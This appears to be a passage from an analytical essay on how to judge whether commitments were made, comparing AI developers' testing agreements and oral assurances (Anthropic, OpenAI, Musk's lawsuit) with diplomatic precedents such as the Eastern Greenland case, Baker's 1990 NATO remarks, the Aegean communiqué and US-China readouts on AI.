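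This sentence is better evidence than anything published about Bletchley Park, because it identifies the companies, the tester and the timing. But the word "major" may let a company treat an update as too small to count. The sentence also doesn't specify how much NIST would see or for how long, though the full agreements may.

In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. An announcement by one party is good evidence that agreements exist, especially when the other parties could easily contradict it. But an outsider can't assume that the new agreements have the same terms as the 2024 ones.

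Announcements also help to check broader claims. Elizabeth Kelly said the US institute had commitments from all the leading developers, but that doesn't prove they had all signed agreements. The Congressional Research Service wrote that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not include all frontier AI companies. Kelly may have meant a narrower group or counted less formal promises.

A company's later conduct is hard to match to a particular agreement. In July 2026 Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. It could have been carrying out the May agreement, following the June order or responding to a separate request. OpenAI's consultations on GPT-5.6 are also hard to match, because the company attributed them to "ongoing engagement" and not to its 2024 agreement. Public evidence of the tests may also become scarcer. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs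 AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the administration implemented the order.

### OpenAI's Pentagon contract

A contract to use models differs from an agreement to test them because the customer may be the party making the safety promises. In 2026 OpenAI signed a contract to provide AI services on the US Defense Department's classified systems. According to the Center for American Progress, it did so one day after the government acted against Anthropic for trying to negotiate its own contract for such work. The department then fought in court to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

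The Center for American Progress argued that OpenAI must have taken note of how the government treated Anthropic. That is plausible, but it leaves the terms of OpenAI's contract uncertain. OpenAI may have accepted conditions that Anthropic had refused, or the department, having just lost one supplier, may have offered OpenAI limits it had denied to Anthropic. The order of events fits both explanations, so an observer would have to compare the permitted-use clauses in OpenAI's contract with those that Anthropic rejected.

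### What an excerpt can establish

Parties under pressure sometimes publish part of an agreement, or somebody leaks part of it. An exact quotation is enough to refute a claim that the agreement doesn't mention a subject. It seldom shows what the parties have to do, because contracts usually put definitions and exceptions elsewhere.

A developer can quote a contract accurately and still mislead readers, because the unpublished terms may change what the quoted clause promises. Suppose a developer published this clause from a military contract: "The customer will not use the system for mass surveillance." The contract's definitions might limit "surveillance" to intercepting private messages, leaving the customer free to analyse location records bought from a data broker. Another clause might allow any lawful use and take precedence in a conflict.

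Withheld clauses can also make a promise stronger. A vague public sentence about "access to major new models" might come with an unpublished schedule that lists the models and gives the tester six weeks with each. Critics who call an agreement weak and supporters who call it robust are both guessing if they have read only one sentence of it.

How much an excerpt reveals about an agreement depends partly on who chose it and why. A company defending its reputation will tend to publish the most reassuring clause, while a leaker may pick the most alarming one. Paraphrases are less reliable than quotations, and nearly all published accounts of the framework are paraphrases. Without the framework's exact wording, nobody can check whether its literal terms have been met.

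If a developer released a powerful closed model in the autumn of 2026 without a government review, a critic could fairly report that and ask the developer why. To show that the developer had broken a commitment under the framework, the critic would need evidence that it had opted in, that the NSA's director had designated the model as covered, and that opting in created a duty to submit the model. But the developer couldn't clear itself by announcing that it had "complied fully with the White House framework", because nobody outside the briefings could check that either.

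## Spoken assurances and remembered conversations

Some promises were allegedly made aloud and have no text. Diplomats have long argued over such promises. In a dispute over Greenland, a court held that a minister's spoken reply bound his country. In a dispute over NATO, historians still disagree about what an American secretary of state offered in 1990. Both disputes help in judging what Anthropic's chief executive told an investor and what OpenAI's founders told Elon Musk.

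### Ihlen's reply about Greenland

On 14 July 1919 the Danish envoy in Christiania (now Oslo) called on Nils Ihlen, Norway's foreign minister. The Paris peace conference was about to consider the Arctic archipelago of Spitsbergen, which Norway wanted, and the envoy said Denmark had no reason to oppose this. He added that Denmark wanted other powers to recognise its sovereignty over all of Greenland, and was confident that Norway would make no difficulties. Ihlen replied that the question would be examined. Eight days later he told the envoy that Norway "would not make any difficulties in the settlement of this question", and wrote a minute of what he had said.

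Denmark asked Norway twice in early 1921 to confirm this in writing and received no answer, according to *Historical Evidence and the Eastern Greenland Case* (Cavell, 2008). That May, Denmark declared sovereignty over all of Greenland and extended its state trading monopoly, which threatened Norwegian hunters and fishermen in the east. Norway objected, and in July 1931 it claimed part of the east coast. Denmark took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

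The court ruled for Denmark in 1933 by twelve votes to two. In the judgment, reproduced by the case-law database WorldCourts, the judges considered it "beyond all dispute" that such a reply from a foreign minister to another state's diplomat binds the minister's country if he gives it on his government's behalf and on a matter within his province. Norway was therefore obliged not to contest Danish sovereignty over Greenland or occupy any part of it.

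The judges rejected part of Denmark's case. Denmark argued that Ihlen had recognised its existing sovereignty, but they found that he had promised only not to obstruct Denmark's claim. He had spoken in the future tense and expected the peace conference to deal with the question, and Denmark had come back two years later to ask for recognition.

Norway wanted an even narrower reading. It argued that Ihlen would have refused if he had known about the monopoly, and that his promise lapsed if no settlement followed. The court answered that Norway could have foreseen the monopoly, which dated from when Denmark and Norway ran Greenland together, and that Ihlen had attached no conditions.

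Dionisio Anzilotti, one of the two dissenters, agreed that the reply was binding. *Dissenting Opinion of M. Anzilotti* states that proof was not an issue because both governments accepted what Ihlen had said, and that no rule of international law required such an agreement to be in writing. In his view, if Norwegian law required Ihlen to get someone's consent, he should have done so before replying. But Anzilotti disagreed with the majority about what Ihlen's undisputed words required. He thought Norway had agreed only to a future settlement in which it could still seek protection for its hunters, and that it would have been free of its promise if Denmark had refused to discuss them.

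Few oral promises are this easy to prove. Ihlen's own note was in Norway's files, and the envoy reported the reply to Copenhagen in similar words the same day. The court had already decided for Denmark on other grounds, so the outcome didn't depend on his promise. Cavell uses documents found later to argue that the court was wrong about one of those grounds, because the Danes did not believe before 1921 that they owned the whole island. She does not dispute that Ihlen gave Norway's consent.

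### "One inch to the east"

On 9 February 1990 James Baker, the American secretary of state, met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev to discuss the unification of Germany. Baker wanted a united Germany to stay in NATO. NATO later admitted most of the Soviet Union's former allies in eastern Europe, and Russian leaders have claimed since the mid-1990s that this broke an American pledge (Shifrinson, 2016).

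The U.S. and Soviet governments each kept a memorandum of conversation, an official's account of a meeting. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1990), Baker says that if American forces stayed in a Germany that belonged to NATO, NATO's jurisdiction would not extend "one inch to the east". The Soviet account, published as the National Security Archive's *Record of Conversation between Mikhail Gorbachev and James Baker* (1990), records him saying nearly the same. The two governments had opposing interests and their accounts still agree, so there is little doubt about the substance of what he said.

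The records differ on one exchange. In the Soviet version, Gorbachev says that a broadening of the NATO zone is unacceptable, and Baker answers, "We agree with that." The State Department released only part of the American memorandum, and the released text lacks this exchange but has a deletion mark at about the same point. Baker also described the talk in a letter to the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl. The passage quoted in NukeWatch's *NATO Expansion* confirms Gorbachev's remark but does not include Baker's agreement.

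Baker was making a proposal, and he told Gorbachev that he did not yet have German agreement, that talks among the two German states and the four wartime Allies might achieve what he proposed, and that there might be a better way. He put the choice to Gorbachev as a question that Gorbachev need not answer. Gorbachev found much of what Baker said realistic but asked him not to expect "a bottom line right now". Ihlen, by contrast, took eight days to give a final answer to a definite request.

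### What the words covered

Baker was discussing where NATO forces could go in a united Germany when he said "one inch to the east", and he didn't name any country to the east. Read literally, the phrase covers Poland as much as East Germany, but Poland came up that day as a neighbour worried about Germany, not as a possible NATO member.

Kramer (2009), in *The Myth of a No-NATO-Enlargement Pledge to Russia*, takes the narrower view. He cites Baker, President George H. W. Bush and Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, who all denied that NATO membership for other Warsaw Pact countries came up at all in the talks on Germany. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, still existed, and in September 1990 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was proposing a joint resolution between it and NATO. Neither side had an obvious reason in February to bargain over whether the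 pact's members would switch alliances.

Other scholars look at more than one meeting. In *NATO Expansion*, Savranskaya and Blanton (2017) describe a "cascade of assurances" from Western leaders in 1990 and 1991 and argue that these concerned Soviet security well beyond East Germany. In *The United States and the NATO Non-extension Assurances of 1990*, Trachtenberg (2021) concludes that American leaders were generally explicit that NATO would not move into the former Warsaw Pact countries, though he doesn't think they meant to mislead anyone. *“Breach of Promise” by the West*, a paper from Germany's federal academy for security policy (BAKS), objects that Savranskaya and Blanton's documents were not new and that the two had merely interpreted them as they preferred.

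Some scholars take positions in between. Shifrinson finds in *Deal or No Deal?* that American officials gave informal assurances against expansion while keeping the option of expanding open. The historian Mary Elise Sarotte has argued that there was never a formal deal, but that American and West German officials briefly implied one was possible, and that this helped them get Gorbachev's consent to begin unification.

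As secretary of state, Baker could speak for the United States but not for NATO's fifteen other members. Because NATO admits new countries only by unanimous agreement, though, an American promise to refuse consent would have been enough to stop enlargement. His limited authority is therefore a weaker objection than the lack of any record that he promised to use that veto.

### The treaty that followed

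Seven months later the six governments signed a treaty, published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office as *Treaty on the Final Settlement with respect to Germany* (1991). It bars foreign troops and nuclear weapons from the former East Germany, even after Soviet forces leave. German units assigned to NATO may go there after the Soviet withdrawal, and the united Germany may belong to alliances. No clause restricts NATO anywhere else.

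The treaty thus replaced Baker's February formula, at least for Germany. NATO's territory moved east to include the former East Germany, and the Soviet Union signed the document that allowed it. It is harder to say whether the treaty also replaced any assurance about Poland, because leaving a subject out of a text does not settle it. The treaty ended the old four-power agreements on Berlin and Germany but has no clause cancelling spoken assurances.

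The negotiators understood the value of writing things down. According to the American account of the signing, the National Security Archive's *September 12 Two-plus-Four Ministerial in Moscow*, ministers met that morning to settle the meaning of one word, "deployed", in the clause on foreign troops. The French foreign minister asked for the minutes to record his satisfaction that the result was a treaty, and so subject to international law. If Soviet negotiators had thought they held a promise about all of eastern Europe, this was the time to ask for it in writing, though they might not have thought to ask while those countries were still their allies.

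The records support the claim that Baker offered Gorbachev an assurance about NATO's eastward extension as part of a possible deal. They don't show that the two men concluded that deal on 9 February, and the dispute over eastern Europe depends on how strong the evidence from the other conversations is. It overstates the evidence to say that the West broke a binding promise or that Moscow invented the assurance.

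### Five tests for an oral promise

- **A record made at the time.** Matching notes from both sides are the best evidence, followed by a note kept by the side it harms. Memories that surface after a quarrel has begun are much weaker. An article in War on the Rocks about later talks with Russia, in October 1993, found that the declassified memorandum revealed more than the memoirs of two senior American officials.
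- **Authority.** As with public statements, the speaker must be entitled to promise the thing in question.
- **Scope.** An observer needs the speaker's words and the question they answered, including any conditions. "We won't make difficulties" means little without the Danish request.
- **Reliance.** It helps to know what the listener did because of the assurance, and whether the speaker could see this. The court did not make Denmark prove that it had relied on Ihlen, so a promise can exist without reliance. Reliance makes breaking it more serious.
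- **Later text.** A subsequent document may repeat the promise, narrow it or replace it. A refusal to confirm it in writing is a warning to the listener, but Norway's refusal in 1921 did not undo what Ihlen had said in 1919.

### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

In March 2024 Anthropic released its Claude 3 models and announced that they set "new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks". This surprised some readers, who believed the company had promised not to lead the AI race. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic AI made the right call* compared the announcement with what Dario Amodei had reportedly told the investor Dustin Moskovitz, and accused Anthropic staff of lying about the company's plans.

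The reports came from people with very different kinds of knowledge.

| Who reported it | What they reported | How they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor | Amodei gave him the impression of a commitment not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch" | First hand, though most participants knew of it only through others' quotations |
| Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI | A similar impression from his own talk with Amodei | First hand |
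| *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* | This was Anthropic's general attitude around 2022, but "not a hard public commitment" | Mostly second hand |
| A commenter who disagreed | The strategy was looser: consider carefully when to release models, and advance capabilities for the sake of safety research | First-hand impression of the strategy |
| Other commenters | Many people had believed in such a commitment | Unnamed sources |

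Anthropic never published the supposed rule. Its safety framework, first issued in September 2023 and revised several times since, did not require the company to stay behind competitors. Amodei has said that he decided against releasing a powerful model in the summer of 2022. Futurism treats this story as part of the company's self-made legend. If true, it fits what Moskovitz and Gwern understood, but it does not show that Anthropic promised to hold back later models.

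Some of Anthropic's defenders said there had been no commitment, only a cautious attitude that a few listeners had taken too literally. Others said that Claude 3 would not have broken one. They argued that, except on a test of graduate-level science questions, it was not much better than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, and that it did worse than a newer version of GPT-4. Critics replied that two quite different people had understood Amodei the same way, and that Anthropic had benefited from its reputation as the company that wouldn't race.

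Amodei ran the company, so he had the authority to make such a commitment, but nobody has published a note or email from the time. The accounts became public after the Claude 3 launch had given people a reason to search their memories. Two similar recollections are better evidence than one, but Gwern gave his after Moskovitz's was circulating, which may have affected how he described his own conversation.

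The scope is also uncertain. "Meaningfully" allows a small lead, and "with a launch" would let Anthropic train a more capable model if it kept the model private. Anthropic's advertising suggests that it thought it had taken the lead on several tests, but not how large it thought the lead was. Claude 3 might have breached a strict rule against releasing anything better than the best rival model, but the defenders have a reasonable case under the wording attributed to Amodei.

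Whether Moskovitz relied on the assurance would matter a good deal, because he invested in Anthropic's first funding round. But the public accounts don't establish whether he heard it before investing, or whether it influenced him. If the conversation came before the safety framework, Anthropic may have changed its policy without telling the people who had heard the old one. If it came afterwards, Amodei was giving an investor a stricter account of the company's plans than the one it had published.

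One participant in the debate listed the main explanations: Moskovitz and Gwern may have read too much into what they heard, Amodei may have expressed himself badly, he may have made a real promise and changed his mind, or he may have chosen ambiguous words on purpose. Each of these would leave two people with the same impression, so their agreement can't show which is right. There is good evidence that Amodei led at least two listeners to believe in a limit on Anthropic's releases, but no proof that he committed the company to one or that Claude 3 broke it.

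### Musk v. OpenAI

Unlike the Anthropic debate, the dispute over OpenAI's founding led to a lawsuit that forced both sides to produce documents and answer questions under oath. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, left in 2018 and sued in 2024. He claimed that the company had promised to remain a nonprofit and to open-source its language models so that anyone could use and modify them. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he called these understandings a "founding agreement" and said that OpenAI broke them when it created a for-profit arm in 2019.

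OpenAI replied that no formal founding agreement existed and that it had spent Musk's donations properly. It also denied ever promising to stay a nonprofit, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Its lawyers told the jury that Musk, who had since founded xAI, was trying to harm a competitor.

Some of the evidence had been public for years. In its certificate of incorporation, filed in December 2015, OpenAI stated that it was not organised for anyone's private gain and that it would seek to open-source its technology for the public benefit "when applicable". That qualifier weakens the alleged promise to publish every model. OpenAI weakened it further in 2024 by releasing a January 2016 email in which its co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as AI advanced, to which Musk replied "Yup".

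The correspondence about staying a nonprofit is better for Musk. In September 2017, during talks about setting up a for-profit company, he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay. Sam Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. A strict reader would not count that as a promise, but an ordinary donor might well have, especially in reply to a demand for commitment.

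The lawsuit also revealed private notes by Greg Brockman, another co-founder. In November 2017 he wrote that he didn't want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because this would be a lie if they adopted a for-profit structure three months later. Musk's side could use the note to argue that the founders were letting him believe something they doubted. But it also suggests Brockman was trying to avoid making the promise Musk later accused OpenAI of breaking.

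Musk's donations are evidence of reliance, but reports differ on their total. SiliconANGLE gives $38 million, while The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* gives about $44 million between 2015 and 2017. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* puts his last contribution four years before the suit, so in 2020. Altman's reply in September 2017 cannot have persuaded Musk to make the donations that came before it, so for those he would need an earlier assurance.

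The trial in Oakland, California, didn't settle any of this, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors reached that finding unanimously on 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours. Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported 11 days of testimony and arguments before the deliberations. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He had asked for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and for the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit conversion, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

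The judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", which was about the deadline. The jury did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had abandoned the founding mission (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk promised to appeal and complained of a "calendar technicality", according to *Musk loses OpenAI court battle*. It is a misreading to cite the verdict as proof that OpenAI never made the promise, though the trial testimony doesn't prove that it did.

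### What the court process added

Before the lawsuit, outsiders could see that OpenAI's founding documents hedged its promise to open-source its technology, and that OpenAI had changed course by adding a for-profit arm in 2019. They could not have known that Musk had demanded a commitment in 2017, how Altman had answered, or what Brockman was writing in private.

The documents were more useful than the testimony. Altman and Musk were both describing conversations from about a decade earlier, with billions of dollars at stake, and testifying under oath does little to improve a person's memory. The emails and notes were written at the time of the events, by people who did not expect a jury to read them. But the documents are compatible with both sides' accounts, because the founders disagreed about how firm an assurance had been. Obtaining every email won't settle that if the emails are ambiguous.

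Most people who receive an oral assurance from an AI company will never get help from a court, but they can make their own record by writing to the speaker the same day. An investor in Moskovitz's position could have written to Amodei: "I understood you to say that Anthropic won't release a model more capable than the best one already on the market; is that right?" A yes would have settled most questions of scope and authority. If Amodei had corrected the sentence or avoided answering, the investor would have known before investing not to rely on the assurance.

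## Joint communiqués and separate national statements

A written record, such as the email an investor could have sent Amodei, is less useful for establishing what was promised when both sides want the wording to stay unclear. Governments that disagree about something neither will give up can still open embassies or start talks if their diplomats find wording that each side can interpret in its own way. They sometimes publish a joint text, called a communiqué, and sometimes publish separate accounts of the meeting, called readouts. An outsider who reads only one side's version can easily think the governments agreed on more than they did.

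### The Brussels communiqué

In the 1970s Greece and Turkey disputed rights to the continental shelf, the seabed off their coasts, in the Aegean Sea. Their prime ministers met in Brussels on 31 May 1975 and gave the press a joint communiqué. According to the text, they had decided to resolve their problems through negotiation and, in the case of the shelf, through the International Court of Justice.

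In August 1976 Greece sued by itself, arguing that the communiqué gave the court jurisdiction. Turkey replied that a communiqué was not an agreement under international law, and that if it were, Turkey would have had to ratify it. Neither prime minister had signed or initialled the document.

The International Court of Justice (1978) rejected Turkey's argument about form, saying it knew of no rule that prevents a communiqué from being a binding agreement. Whether this one was binding depended on its "actual terms" and on the circumstances in which the two governments drew it up.

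Greece relied on the strongly worded French original, in which the prime ministers "ont décidé" (have decided) that the problems "doivent être résolus" (must be resolved). But in the next paragraph they brought forward a meeting of experts on the continental shelf, which the court found hard to reconcile with an immediate, unqualified commitment to let either side sue.

The earlier correspondence also counted against Greece. In February 1975 Turkey had agreed in principle to go to court, but only jointly and after talks on a special agreement, a document defining the questions for the judges. Greece produced a draft at a meeting in Rome in May, but Turkey said it wasn't ready to discuss it. The judges thought it unlikely that Turkey's prime minister had dropped these conditions less than two weeks later, in language as loose as the communiqué's. After Brussels, Greece still described a special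 agreement as "necessary", and it didn't cite the communiqué as grounds for suing alone until it filed the case.

The court held by twelve votes to two that it had no jurisdiction. It declined to rule on what else the communiqué might imply and left that to the two governments. On this reasoning, nobody can dismiss the Bletchley chair's statement merely because it is unsigned, but a strong verb alone wouldn't have bound anyone. An observer would also want to know what each company had been willing to accept beforehand.

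### "Acknowledges" in English and Chinese

When President Nixon visited China in 1972, the governments in Beijing and Taipei each claimed to be the government of all China, including Taiwan. In the Shanghai Communiqué, the United States "acknowledges" that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait hold that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it. The Chinese text uses *renshi dao*, roughly "is aware". In both languages, the United States described what Chinese people believed and said it did not challenge that belief.

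The two governments issued another communiqué when they established diplomatic relations in 1979. In the English text, preserved in the American Institute in Taiwan's *Joint Communique* (1979), the United States "acknowledges the Chinese position" on Taiwan. The American side had taken care to avoid the word "recognises", but this time the Chinese version used *cheng ren*, which is close to that in meaning, according to Clark in *China-US recognition*.

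In another clause of the same document, the United States "recognizes" the People's Republic as the sole legal government of China. An English reader can infer from the change of verb that the United States accepted Beijing's government but only took note of its claim to Taiwan. The Chinese text doesn't show this distinction because it uses *chengren* in both clauses.

Accounts differ on how this happened. Clark reports that the Americans later said they had missed the nuance, while *Joint Communiqué on the Establishment of Diplomatic Relations* describes an attempt by China to change the meaning. It also quotes Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, who told a Senate hearing that his government considered the English text binding and that "acknowledge" was the word that was "determinative for the U.S."

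Christopher could say what the United States meant, but he couldn't decide what China had agreed to. Together, the two texts establish that Washington recognised the government in Beijing, but not that it accepted Beijing's position on Taiwan. Anyone who cites only the Chinese version as evidence that it did is using wording the Americans disowned. The two countries exchanged ambassadors despite the mismatch.

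### The Leap Day statements

Governments that can't agree on a joint text may each publish their own. In February 2012 the American envoy Glyn Davies met North Korean negotiators in Beijing. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), they left without an agreement or even a draft statement, and Davies told a reporter that the word "breakthrough" was going "way too far". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *N.Korea Agrees to Nuclear, Missile and Uranium Enrichment Activity Moratoria* (2012) reported that five days later, on 29 February, both governments simultaneously released statements on the results. The press called the agreement the Leap Day deal.

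| Subject | American statement | North Korean statement |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests and long-range missile launches | North Korea will suspend both | The same |
| Yongbyon nuclear site | North Korea will suspend nuclear activities, including uranium enrichment | North Korea will suspend uranium enrichment |
| International inspectors | They will monitor the halt to enrichment and confirm that a reactor is disabled | They may monitor the halt to enrichment |
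| Duration | None given | "While productive dialogues continue" |
| Food aid | A proposed 240,000 tonnes, with intensive monitoring | A promised 240,000 tonnes, with the prospect of more |
| Sanctions | They do not target ordinary people's livelihoods | The same, and later talks will give priority to lifting them |
| Light water reactors | Not mentioned | Later talks will also give priority to supplying them |
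| Satellite launches | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Most of the differences favour whichever government wrote the statement. Global Issues' *North Korea's Pivot* (2012) reported within a day that the Korean Central News Agency had included the lifting of sanctions and the supply of reactors, while the American statements had included neither. North Korea had also left itself free to stop whenever it judged the dialogue unproductive.

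The deal failed over satellite launches, which neither statement mentioned. According to the Council of American Ambassadors' *North Korea's New Leadership Fails its First Diplomatic Test*, North Korea said sixteen days after the announcement that it would put a satellite into orbit. American officials replied that they had warned the North Koreans during the talks that a satellite launch would break the deal. North Korea insisted that a satellite launch was not a missile launch. It launched the rocket on 13 April, the rocket broke up soon after take-off, and the United States cancelled the food aid.

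Brookings' *North Korea* called the planned launch "a clear violation" of the agreement, and Cha (2012), in *North Korea's Rocket Launch*, also wrote that Pyongyang had defied the deal. There is a good case for this view, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit uses much the same technology as a long-range missile. Both sides also knew the issue would come up. New Paradigms Forum's *Unpacking the U.S.-DPRK Leap Day "Agreement"* recounts that North Korea had given satellite names to its launches in 1998 and 2009.

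But that history makes the omission harder to excuse. In 2009 the UN Security Council had demanded that North Korea conduct no launch "using ballistic missile technology", which covers satellite launches. American negotiators could have insisted on the same phrase. Perhaps they tried and North Korea refused, in which case they knew the two sides had not agreed about satellites.

The reported warning, if accurate, shows that North Korea knew how the Americans would react, but not that it accepted their interpretation. Similarly, American negotiators attached unilateral statements to the SALT arms agreements of 1972 that the Soviet Union had not accepted. A stronger criticism is that the launch violated the Security Council's resolutions, regardless of what the two governments had agreed in February.

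### Xi on the Spratly Islands

On 25 September 2015 Xi Jinping stood beside President Obama at the White House and said that "China does not intend to pursue militarization". He was talking about the Spratlys, reefs and islets in the South China Sea where China had been building runways and housing. He also said that the construction did not target or affect any country. Xinhua's *China not to pursue militarization of Nansha Islands in South China Sea* (2015) uses the Chinese name for the Spratlys, the Nansha Islands.

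Xi's statement did not cover the whole South China Sea. In February 2016 China deployed surface-to-air missiles on an island in the Paracels, a separate group to the north-west. Rappler's *US presses Xi on South China Sea non-militarization* reports that the White House responded by urging Xi to extend his "non-militarization pledge" to the entire sea. This suggests that American officials did not think he had already included the Paracels.

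The same request described his stated intention as a pledge. Later that year, a New York Times headline called it a vow (*New photos cast doubt on China’s vow not to militarize disputed islands*). In 2020 the State Department quoted Xi's words correctly but accused China of failing to keep its promises, as VOVWORLD's *US criticizes China for breaking promises in East Sea* reported. By then China had put anti-ship cruise missiles and expanded military radar on its Spratly outposts.

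One can reasonably argue that the statement was a commitment. Coders applying the G7 definition treat "intend to" as a commitment verb, and Xi was speaking in public, as head of state, beside the leader of the country most likely to rely on his words. But he set no time period and didn't define "militarization", and Chinese officials have since argued that defensive equipment doesn't count. A court that read unclear declarations narrowly might well have found no binding promise.

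Anti-ship missiles are hard to reconcile with what Xi said, on any ordinary meaning of "militarization", so an observer can say with confidence that China did what he had said it did not intend to do. To show that he broke a promise, the observer must also show that he was giving up the freedom to change his mind. AI companies keep the same freedom when they announce that they have "no plans" to do something.

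### The Lima readouts on nuclear weapons

Xi met President Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024, and the two governments published separate accounts. The White House published *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's foreign ministry posted two accounts on 17 November, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) at 08:28 and *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) at 12:04.

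| What the two presidents affirmed or stressed | White House | China, 08:28 | China, 12:04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International cooperation on AI and "AI for good" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dealing with the risks of AI and making it safer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prudence in developing military AI | Yes | No | Yes |

China's 08:28 text left out AI risks and military AI, which the American readout included. By lunchtime, it was wrong to conclude from this omission that Xi had refused to endorse those points or that the White House had exaggerated.

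The clause on nuclear weapons appears in all three texts in almost the same English. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said beforehand that it would be in the readout and that the two countries had never made this statement before (The White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)). The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* identified it as the only notable development in an American readout that otherwise resembled the previous year's. Two rivals that publish the same sentence within hours of each other have almost certainly agreed on it in advance.

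Small differences in wording remain. The presidents "affirmed" the need for human control in the American readout and "stressed" it in the 08:28 Chinese one. This difference exists only in English. The Chinese-language readout, which a Shanghai newspaper printed alongside Xi's speech *共担时代责任 共促亚太发展* (2024), has only *ying* ("should") before the words about keeping humans in control. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) went further than either government by adding "instead of AI", which makes explicit what the others leave to context.

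The shared sentence requires little. The two presidents affirmed a "need to maintain" human control, which implies that both countries already had it, so neither had to change anything. They didn't define control, so a government could let AI assess warnings of an attack and recommend a response, give a human only minutes to approve it, and still claim to comply. They also didn't provide any way to check compliance. The sentence is a shared principle, and perhaps a weak commitment not to abandon present practice.

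The accounts differ in more familiar ways on other subjects. In the Chinese readout, Biden says that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". The American readout lacks this remark and refers to a "one China policy", where the Chinese text uses the phrase "one-China principle". Both accounts include the same seven principles for managing the relationship, but the White House lists competition first and the Chinese ministry lists mutual respect first.

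### Trump and Xi on AI in 2026

The accounts of President Trump's meetings with Xi in 2026 match less well. After their summit in Beijing in May, the White House claimed that the two had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and confirmed a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither point, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* found that China's official readouts also left out rare earths, although the White House had announced Chinese commitments on them. It suggested that Beijing might want to keep its flexibility. Both governments used the term "strategic stability", but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argued that they defined it differently.

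AI became more prominent when Xi visited Washington in September. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) describes China's readout, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue an AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology. The White House announced a more definite plan for a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also reports a planned channel for AI incidents.

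The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). Two months later, the Chinese government's English account of their next meeting still used "artificial intelligence". The discrepancy is minor, but it shows how an outsider can check one side's report of an agreement against the other side's later wording.

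The next meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. The following day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. In the same interview he said more narrowly that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes both statements. The second could exclude a drone choosing a single target, because it covers only "major" operations.

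Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports no agreement on military AI. In this account, Xi says that the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", and Trump does not respond on the subject. Xinhua reports elsewhere that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship, so it could have used the same wording for AI.

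Lima is a reason not to make too much of the omission, because a fuller Chinese account may yet appear. Bessent was also describing one of the trip's achievements on television and had reason to make it sound firm. His phrase "when it says that both sides agree" suggests he may have had a document in mind, which would be worth requesting. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. The 2024 Lima sentence therefore has better support than Bessent's broader claim, although it covers only nuclear weapons and one of the presidents behind it has left office.

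### How to compare two accounts of an agreement

The comparison works best in this order:

1. **Collect every version in every language.** Include fact sheets, briefings and later overviews, and note when each came out. If nobody on the team reads one of the languages, find someone who does, since a translator may have added or removed a distinction.
2. **Align the clauses.** Put those on the same subject side by side, and copy the verb exactly. Record who is speaking in each, because "the two presidents affirmed" and "Xi said" are evidence of different things.
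3. **Mark whatever appears in only one version.** Treat it as that side's claim until the other side confirms it. Its absence elsewhere may mean disagreement, but it may also mean haste or a different audience.
4. **Treat the shared wording as the agreed minimum.** Where one version is broader, use the part that both contain. On Yongbyon in 2012, for example, that was a halt to uranium enrichment, with inspectors to monitor it.
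5. **Check whether the shared words had a shared meaning.** Look at what each side had said before the meeting, as the judges did with Greece and Turkey, and list the obvious cases that the words leave open. Satellites would have been on such a list in 2012.

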